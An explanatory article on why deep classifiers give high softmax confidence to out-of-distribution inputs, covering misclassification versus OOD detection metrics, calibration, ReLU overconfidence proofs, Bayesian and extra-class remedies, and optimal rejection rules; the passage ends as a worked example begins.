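# Why deep classifiers are overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs, and why scores that catch their errors can fail to catch those inputs

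## The two detection tasks and how scores are judged

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. It also outputs a number between 0 and 1 with each answer, which people commonly read as the network's confidence. This number is often too high. It can be high when the answer is wrong, and also when the input belongs to none of the classes. For example, a network trained on digits can classify random noise as a numeral with more than 90% confidence.

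Engineers want a score that ranks predictions by how trustworthy they are, so that a system can act on the most trustworthy ones and pass the rest to a person. Researchers have mostly split this problem into separate tasks. Misclassification detection, or failure prediction, means telling a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling inputs from other distributions apart from ID inputs, whether or not the classifier gets the ID inputs right. A score can be perfect at misclassification detection and worse than chance at OOD detection. Failure detection combines the two tasks and means rejecting every prediction that shouldn't be trusted, whatever the cause.

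### From an input to a confidence

A trained network passes an input through its layers until it reaches a vector of activations, the final-layer features h. One last linear layer computes a raw number for each class from that vector, the logit: z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k and b_k are the weights and offset that the network learned for class k. The softmax function then turns the K logits into probabilities:

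p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. When used as a score to rank inputs, it is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the network cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The closest output is an even spread across the known classes. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as −5, −8 and −9, which are each ten lower.

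The final-layer features h also limit detection, because the logits depend on the input only through h. If a photograph of an unknown animal produces the same h as a photograph of a known one, both get the same logits. This is called feature overlap, and no score computed from h alone can distinguish the two photographs.

Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is the usual alternative to MSP. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. Entropy depends on all the class probabilities and MSP only on the largest, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP but entropies of 1 and 1.5 bits. With two classes, the two scores always rank inputs identically.

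Neither score shows where the uncertainty comes from. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 carries aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity in the data and would remain after more training. An input unlike anything in the training set should produce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. A single softmax output of (0.5, 0.5) could reflect either kind. Some methods therefore compare several predictions for the same input, either from separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or from one network run repeatedly with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). They often use mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network outputs (1, 0) and another outputs (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the mutual information is 1 bit. If both output (0.5,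 0.5), the average is the same but the mutual information is zero, because the networks give the same ambiguous prediction.

### What counts as out of distribution

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier work had not formally defined OOD, and they proposed a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the reference's. The definition covers inputs together with their labels, so a photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals because the animal data contain no cars labeled "car".

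Test data can differ from training data through semantic shift, where new classes appear, or covariate shift, where the inputs look different but their correct labels are still among the known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift strictly, as test and training labels with no class in common. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID because a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog, for example, as a dog. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same convention.

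Detectors do not always distinguish new classes from changes of appearance. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods meant to find new classes had mostly been responding to changes of appearance, which even a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects almost perfectly. A detector that responds to appearance seems to work well when the OOD images differ in style as well as content, but it also rejects images of known classes that merely look different.

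Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of small object photographs (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near-OOD inputs. Their far-OOD inputs are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a clean division by meaning, so they sort its OOD sets by how well existing detectors do on them. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are the ones these detectors find harder, so a finding that detectors struggle with them partly follows from how the sets were sorted.

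Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, question whether the OOD label is the right target. They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is a covariate shift, a meerkat is near-OOD, and a house number is far-OOD. The classifier is bound to be wrong about the meerkat and the house number, but it may well be right about the unfamiliar ape, and it may be wrong about an ordinary bear. They argue that researchers should test scores against the classifier's errors rather than someone's judgement of what is an outlier, if the purpose is to prevent silent errors.

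### Judging a ranking: seven inputs by hand

Suppose a classifier receives five ID inputs and two OOD inputs. It gets three of the ID inputs right, with softmax confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and two wrong, with 0.70 and 0.60. The OOD inputs get 0.97 and 0.92.

The most common measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For misclassification detection, there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in all six, so the AUROC is 100%.

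For OOD detection, AUROC compares each of the five ID inputs with each of the two OOD inputs, which makes ten pairs. The ID input at 0.99 scores higher than both OOD inputs, the one at 0.95 scores higher than only the OOD input at 0.92, and the other three score lower than both. The ID input therefore scores higher in three of the ten pairs, so the AUROC is 30%, below the 50% expected from random scores.

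FPR95 is the share of inputs the system should reject but accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the inputs it should accept. Lower is better. With so few inputs, the threshold has to accept all of those it should accept to reach 95%.

| Task | Should accept | Should reject | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | 3 right ID | 2 wrong ID | 100% | 0% |
| OOD detection | 5 ID | 2 OOD | 30% | 100% |
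| Failure detection | 3 right ID | 2 wrong ID, 2 OOD | 75% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues instead count OOD inputs as the positive class, so they fix the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and report the share of ID inputs rejected. In the example, that share is four of five, or 80%, instead of 100%. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but it depends on which ID inputs are included. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving out misclassified ID inputs when testing on new classes, because the usual protocol rewards a score for ranking those mistakes highly. Without the two mistakes, the example has six pairs, three of them in order, so the AUROC rises from 30% to 50% even though no confidence has changed.

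The third measure, AURC, is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance levels. If the system accepts the five ID inputs one by one, from most to least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.13. No ordering could do better, because the two wrong predictions already come last. If the system ranks all seven inputs and the OOD ones count as errors, the average is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a perfect ordering.

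Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for failure detection because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well a method ranks its mistakes. Some scoring methods alter the network, and one that makes it less accurate may add mistakes that are easy to catch. AUROC can then rise even though the system has become worse. To judge ranking alone, researchers subtract the best attainable AURC and report the excess.

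### Overconfidence, calibration and order

The five ID predictions in the example have an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 60%. The classifier is therefore overconfident even on ID inputs, but MSP still perfectly separates its mistakes from its correct predictions. Multiplying all seven confidences by 0.725 lowers the average on the ID inputs to 60%, matching the accuracy, but leaves the two AUROCs at 100% and 30%.

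A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its size. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a five-layer network of a much older design. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation (a way of standardising activations during training) or weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes. They proposed that a network that already classifies nearly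 all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence in them. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the fit of the predicted probabilities got worse.

Some remedies change the training, but the best known, temperature scaling, leaves the network unchanged. It divides all logits by a single number T, chosen by fitting the probabilities to held-out labelled data. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe it as still the most popular calibration method. They prove that raising the temperature raises the entropy, and that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

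That result concerns the order of classes within one input. Detection depends on the order of inputs, and there the position is less tidy. Write d_j for the lead of the top logit over rival j. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j / T))

With two classes, the input with the larger gap between its logits has the higher confidence at every temperature. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) points out that with three classes, changing the temperature can change the ranking. Suppose one input's top logit exceeds both others by 1, while another input's top logit exceeds one by 0.1 and the other by 3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so their order reverses. At a low temperature the ranking depends mostly on the gap to the second-largest logit, while at a high temperature it depends on the gaps to all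 the other logits.

In practice, temperature scaling seems to change the order of inputs only slightly. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that it consistently improved ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports that one fitted temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with no change in the risk–coverage curve. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns, however, that rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse, and that no scale is the natural one. These findings are probably compatible, since a temperature fitted for calibration may be far from the extremes that a free choice of scale allows. Still, the small effect on order is an empirical observation about fitted temperatures, not a proven result.

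Better calibration can come with a worse ranking. Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, found that histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with one of a few values, lowered the AUROC for finding mistakes, because inputs in the same bin become tied and lose their order. Rounding can lower the AUROC in the same way. Jaeger and colleagues noticed that very confident networks produce many softmax values that a computer rounds to exactly 1. For a vision transformer (a widely used type of image network) on CIFAR-10, moving from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for finding mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%.

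A score can also be calibrated without separating correct predictions from errors. In the example, a score of 0.6 for every ID input would be perfectly calibrated but would have an AUROC of 50%. Calibration on familiar data also does not guarantee anything about unfamiliar data. Guo and colleagues assume throughout that training, validation and test inputs come from one distribution.

### How one score came to serve both tasks

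Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) gave an early demonstration of extreme confidence on meaningless inputs in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept, for each class, the image that had so far drawn the highest confidence from the network. Some runs altered pixels directly and produced images that looked like television static. Others evolved a small formula that generated the whole image, producing regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

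Both the static and the regular patterns reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations on a network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, though none of the images looked like a digit. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. The static had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though for 45 of the 1,000 classes at least one static image exceeded 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence on natural photographs.

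Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. After fifteen rounds of retraining, evolution still produced new images that fooled the digit network. Retraining helped the ImageNet network, whose median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

They start from the fact that a classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. To learn it, the network divides the space of all possible images into class regions, which may be far larger than the areas the training images occupy. An image deep inside a region can get high confidence without resembling any training image. A model that also estimated p(x), how likely the image itself is, could discount such a prediction. The experiment proves that such images exist, but because its algorithm searched for high-confidence images, it doesn't show how confident the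 network would be on ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested inputs that nobody had optimised. A small digit classifier given random Gaussian noise had an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the probabilities are rarely spread evenly across the classes.

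They argued that MSP was still useful. A score of 91% on noise makes no sense as an estimate of how likely the network is to be right, but real digits scored even higher, and MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed MSP as a common baseline for misclassification detection and OOD detection, and tested it on images, text and speech. Some of their results follow, in per cent.

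| Training data | AUROC, wrong vs right | OOD inputs | AUROC, OOD vs ID | Mean confidence on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97 | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST digits | 97 | Typeface letters | 85 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | Scene photographs | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | Scene photographs | 91 | 56 |
| Film reviews | 82 | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroups | 89 | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
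| Newspaper text | 96 | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| Newspaper text | 96 | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

MSP did about equally well at both tasks on the photographs, which made a shared baseline seem reasonable. The text results were already less encouraging. For a network that tagged parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP scored 96% at detecting the network's mistakes but only 61% at detecting weblog text as OOD. Weblogs are close in style to newspaper prose, and the network's average confidence on weblog words was 93%.

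These figures are mainly of historical interest, for two reasons. First, several of the tests are not OOD detection by later definitions. Product reviews are still positive or negative, and words in a weblog are still nouns and verbs, so the shift is covariate and the classifier may be right about most of the inputs. Second, Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID side of the comparison in two ways, once as the correctly classified test inputs and once as all test inputs. That choice changed the result in the seven-input example from 50% to 30%.

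One experiment in the same paper shows the difference between the two tasks. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to recorded speech and gave it to a network that recognised basic speech sounds. The error rate rose only slightly, from 29.69% on clean speech to 30.43% on noisy speech. MSP therefore had few extra errors to detect, and it detected the noisy recordings with an average AUROC of 80%. A second component, which reconstructed the input from the network's internal activations and learned to tell clean recordings from distorted ones, reached 97%.

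## Proofs about confidence far from the training data

The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues and the 91% confidence on random noise were observations about particular networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a general result about networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The result covers networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, and average or max pooling.

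### Following an input outward

Each ReLU in a network is either on or off for a given input. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its layers combine into one affine map, z(x) = Vx + a. The matrix V has one row per class, and the vector a has one offset per class. Each pattern of on and off units has its own V and a. There are finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions. Each region is a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, and some regions extend to infinity. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 3), has three regions, which meet at x = 1 and x = 3.

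As a number t grows, the scaled input tx moves along a ray from the origin. If two points of the ray lie in the same convex region, so does everything between them, so the ray can never re-enter a region it has left. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region, the logit of class k is t(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let k be the class with the largest v_k · x. Its lead over a rival j is

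d_j = t (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The factor multiplying t is positive for every rival, so every lead grows in proportion to t. The exponentials in MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j)) therefore shrink to zero, and the confidence tends to 1.

The proof requires one logit to grow faster than all the others, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region's V has two identical rows. Two different rows can still give the same v · x, but only for a vanishingly small set of directions, so the theorem holds for almost every input. If the two fastest-growing logits had identical rows, they would rise together and the confidence would settle below 1. This could happen if every unit in some layer switched off far from the data, making the output constant. Otherwise, Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network, but they don't prove this.

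Suppose a two-class network has logits 0.5x and −0.5x in its last region. The difference between them is x, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which is 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If the training data lie around x = 2, an unfamiliar input at x = 10 gets a higher confidence than the data. A temperature of 5 divides the difference by 5, which lowers the confidence at x = 10 to 0.88, but the confidence reaches 0.99995 again at x = 50. Temperature scaling therefore only increases the distance at which the network becomes this confident. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the far-away inputs have the highest confidence.

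### A classifier that becomes uncertain far away

Softmax alone does not cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

z_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax spreads the probability almost evenly over the K classes. Hein and colleagues prove that every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

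r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

where α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and α = 100, any input more than 2.64 units from the nearest training point gets a probability between 9% and 11% for every class. Both kinds of network use softmax, so the difference comes from the logits, which grow without limit in one and fade in the other.

### Several scores and several networks

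Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles compare several predictions, which might disagree far from the training data even if each is overconfident. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies four scores: MSP, the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and mutual information. It proves that all four approach fixed values as an input moves away from the training data, including when they combine several ReLU networks.

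They were concerned with changes such as a shift in a hospital's patients, so they let a single feature grow without limit and held the others fixed. The input again eventually stays in one region. Their proof assumes that V has no zero entries there, so that every logit goes to plus or minus infinity, and then shows that the probabilities stop responding to small changes in the input. The affine form also shows more directly that the scores converge. Each logit changes at a constant rate, so the probability of the class with the highest rate approaches 1, or several tied classes share the probability in fixed proportions. Since every network's probabilities converge, any score that depends continuously on them converges too.

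The fixed value can be high or low, depending on whether the networks agree. If two networks both become certain of class 1, their mutual information tends to zero and the input looks familiar, but if they become certain of different classes, it tends to its maximum and correctly flags the input. The theorem therefore rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't determine whether the networks will agree. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods cannot detect OOD inputs reliably. The proof supports this in the sense that the methods offer no guarantee, but it does not show that they fail on any particular input.

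In experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. Mutual information was also lowest around the training data, as it should be. The proof's assumption that V has no zero entries fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to a feature's axis, because moving along the boundary leaves the prediction unchanged. About 6.3% of the points in one plot violated this assumption. The proof also does not cover categorical features, which cannot grow without limit.

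### A Gaussian over the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the trained value of each weight with a Gaussian distribution and averaged the predictions over it. They mostly used a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. This approximation can be added to a trained network without retraining.

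Their theory covers two classes and relies on two approximations. It treats the network's output as linear in the weights near their trained values, and it uses a closed formula for the averaged probability. The confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)), with

z(x) = m(x) / √(1 + (π/8) v(x))

where m is the trained network's lead of one class over the other and v is the variance of that lead under the Gaussian. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to t and v in proportion to t². The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and z approaches a constant. In the two-class example, suppose the slope of the lead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The confidence is then 0.78 at x = 2 and 0.83 at x = 10, and it stays at about 0.83 from there on.

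A Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is enough for such a limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence far from the training data is at most 1 / (1 + exp(−b)), where b = ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8), μ is the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance in any direction. If μ has length 1, this bound is 0.83 for λ = 1 but 0.9999999 for λ = 0.01, so a bound below 1 can still allow extreme overconfidence. The bound also doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs get lower confidence than in-distribution ones. In the example with λ = 1, confidence rises with distance, from 0.78 to 0.83. Detection works only if the variance is large enough in the directions where OOD inputs lie.

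Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on random noise with its pixel values multiplied by 100 or 2,000. A plain network trained on two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes had a mean confidence of 98.9% on the noise and an AUROC of 11.3%. Temperature scaling did not change the AUROC, while a Gaussian over the last layer's weights raised it to 99.5%. They also tested networks with more classes, which the proof does not cover. Some of the AUROCs follow, in per cent.

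| Training data | OOD inputs | Plain network | Last-layer Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 10.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scene photographs | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise × 2,000 | 2.8 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 92.0 |

The last-layer Gaussian failed on scaled noise for MNIST, where mean confidence stayed at 99.9%. A more elaborate Gaussian over all layers reached an AUROC of 97.3% on the same noise. The good results on noise are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussian using unscaled uniform noise. A wider Gaussian also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. On the two CIFAR-10 classes, mean confidence on ordinary test images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%.

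### Whether these results conflict

The two papers' theorems are compatible, although one title reports that uncertainty estimates fail and the other that a Gaussian fixes overconfidence. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the scores settle at some fixed value, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence settles below 1.

Drawing individual networks from the Gaussian shows how both can hold. In the example, the slope is positive in 84% of draws. Far from the training data, every drawn network's confidence approaches 1, with 84% of the networks predicting class 1 and the rest class 2. The averaged confidence therefore approaches 0.84, close to the 0.83 from the approximate formula. The theorem of Hein and colleagues still holds for each drawn network.

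The two proofs also differ in other assumptions. Ulmer and Cinà move one feature, allow any number of classes and consider a finite set of networks. Kristiadi and colleagues scale the whole input, consider two classes and use a Gaussian over the weights with some spread in every direction. A finite ensemble has no such spread, so its members can all predict the same wrong class, and the bound that keeps confidence below 1 doesn't apply to it.

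Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that the earlier bound can be loose and that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data. They add a random term to each logit, which is equivalent to adding infinitely many ReLU features. The term has almost no variance near the data, but its variance grows with the cube of the distance, so z shrinks towards zero instead of settling at a constant. Under approximations similar to those in the earlier paper, they prove that the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K.

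### An extra class that outgrows the others

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtained a guarantee from a single network by adding a class for OOD inputs. An ordinary "none of these" class does not provide one. Its logit grows linearly like the others, so in some directions a known class can still win. Rashid and colleagues instead compute the extra logit from the squares of the final-layer features:

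z_extra = w · h² + b, with every entry of w positive

When the features grow in proportion to t, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to t, while the extra class's logit grows in proportion to t². Rashid and colleagues prove that no known class's confidence can then tend to 1, whatever the rest of the network is. For ReLU networks, under a condition like the one on identical rows, they prove that the extra class ends up with the largest logit in almost every direction.

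The two-class example shows how the remedies differ. The table gives the confidence in class 1 at three distances.

| Method | x = 2 | x = 10 | x = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.88 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 5 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Gaussian over the slope | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The same Gaussian with 0.1x³ added to the variance | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Extra class with logit 0.1x² − 3 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

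Rashid and colleagues tested the extra class on noise moved 10,000 units or more from the data. Their method had an FPR95 of 0% on all five training sets, compared with 99.4% to 100% for standard networks. A network with an ordinary extra class, trained on MNIST, rejected all the noise when they scaled it up from the origin, but accepted 99.9% when they shifted the noise in a random direction.

### How far the proofs reach

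Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. In uniform noise with thousands of pixels, the brightest pixel is already close to 1, which leaves almost no room for scaling. Hein and colleagues had to multiply such noise by a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers before the classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. Training on noise images raised this factor for three of the four datasets, but scaled noise could still produce high confidence.

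They then clipped the scaled noise back to the allowed range, and at least 98.7% of the clipped images still had a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore produce the same overconfidence, but these images are unusual, because clipping after scaling by a factor of 8.1 sets about 88% of the pixel values to full brightness. Clipping also moves the image off the ray, so the theorem no longer covers it.

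The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was less confident on unfamiliar photographs than on scaled noise. Its mean confidence was 74% to 80% on four collections of these photographs, compared with 95% on its own test images. MSP detected the unfamiliar photographs with AUROCs of 85% to 87%. If these photographs lay far out on such rays, we would expect confidence close to 1 and an AUROC far below chance, as on scaled noise.

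Methods that solve the far-away problem do not necessarily improve detection on natural images. The last-layer Gaussian raised the AUROC on scaled noise by about 89 points for CIFAR-10 but by less than one point on house numbers and scenes. Rashid and colleagues tested a method that models the density of the final-layer features, and it rejected all the far-away noise. But on a more realistic mix of OOD images, its FPR95 was 38.0% for CIFAR-10 and 47.7% for MNIST, compared with 10.9% for the standard network on MNIST. Their own extra class did well on the CIFAR-10 mix, at 6.0%, but an ordinary extra class without the guarantee reached 5.7%. The 300,000 auxiliary images used to train both probably explain their success better than the squared features do.

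The proofs also do not carry over directly to many current architectures. Transformers commonly use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each input separately. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the logits bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1, whereas batch normalisation does not bound them for inputs outside the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to an unbounded expected output, but a single such layer keeps it bounded for every training set. They also show that no single bound covers all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, so the bound depends on the training process. Even with bounded logits, confidence can be very high,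 reaching 0.99999998 with ten classes and logits between −10 and 10.

Many transformers also replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that behaves like ReLU for large inputs. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve x² between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides of that range. This suggests that the logits of GELU classifiers can also grow without limit, although these networks had one input and predicted a number instead of a class.

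Rocha and colleagues also discuss a contrasting finding by Kang and colleagues. On eight datasets with shifted inputs, the predictions of convolutional networks and transformers tended towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the one that minimises the average training loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy on equally many examples of each class, that constant is equal probability for every class, so confidence falls with distance from the training data. Unlimited growth of the logits therefore cannot be the general explanation for high confidence on natural OOD images. That confidence depends on the features the network computes from the images.

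## What the best possible score for each task would measure

A real network can only estimate the quantities that detection depends on. But even a system that had the true class probabilities for every input, and the input's exact density among ID and OOD data, would need two different scores. The best score for misclassification detection is the probability that the prediction is wrong. The best score for OOD detection is the input's density among OOD data divided by its density among ID data.

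### The probability of error

C. K. Chow published the rule for rejecting likely mistakes in 1970. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If e(x) is the probability that the prediction for input x is wrong, then predicting costs e(x) on average. The system should therefore predict when e(x) is below c and reject otherwise. For a classifier that always picks the most probable class,

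e(x) = 1 − max_k p(k | x)

so the system rejects an input when its largest class probability is at most 1 − c, which is how *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system predicts only if the largest probability exceeds 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision.

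The same ordering of inputs is best whether the system has to meet a target error rate or accept a fixed share of inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that it also gives the lowest expected AURC. A prediction that is accepted earlier counts towards the error rate at more acceptance levels, so the predictions least likely to be wrong should come first.

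How common an input is plays no part in this score. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat misclassification detection as a statistical test between two groups, the inputs that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The best score for such a test is the ratio of the two groups' densities. If p(x) is the density of all inputs and E is the overall error rate, the ratio is

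p_right(x) / p_wrong(x) = [p(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − E)] / [p(x) e(x) / E]

The density p(x) cancels, which leaves a constant times (1 − e(x)) / e(x). Ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by e(x).

Heng and Soh prove that MSP is optimal if, for every input, it equals the probability that the prediction is correct. This is much stricter than a low ECE, which only requires confidence and accuracy to agree on average within each bin. Chow also assumed complete knowledge of the true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which his rule did poorly when they were badly estimated. Real networks don't meet Heng and Soh's condition even on ID inputs. For EVA, a large image classifier, Heng and Soh lowered the AURC on ImageNet from 0.033 to 0.023 by replacing MSP with the gap between the two largest logits.

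A real network also doesn't always pick the most probable class. If the true probabilities are (0.99, 0.01) and the network picks the second class, its error probability is 0.99 instead of 0.01. The difference, 0.98, is the network's regret, the part of its error probability that a perfect classifier would avoid.

### The density ratio

An OOD detector has to catch as many outliers as possible without flagging too many ID inputs. Suppose it may flag 5% of ID inputs. Flagging one region of the input space might use up 1% and catch 30% of the outliers, while another might use up 4% and catch 40%. The first catches 30 outliers for each ID input it gives up (if both kinds are equally common) and the second catches 10, so the detector should flag the first region before the second. In general, it should flag inputs in order of

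g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

until it has used up its allowance. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) apply it to OOD detection in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers at every share of ID inputs flagged, so no other score has a higher AUROC or a lower FPR95.

Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ratio depends only on the two densities, not on the labels, the classifier or the penalty for its mistakes. An ordinary classifier learns from labels and has no training signal for this ratio.

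The ideal score also depends on the outliers. Detecting house numbers and detecting unfamiliar animals would require different ratios, even with the same classifier. If the outliers were spread evenly over the input space, p_out would be constant and the detector could flag the inputs with the lowest ID density. For other outlier distributions, low ID density is not generally the best criterion.

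### Three inputs

Consider three inputs to a two-class problem. The class probabilities are those that apply if the input comes from the ID distribution.

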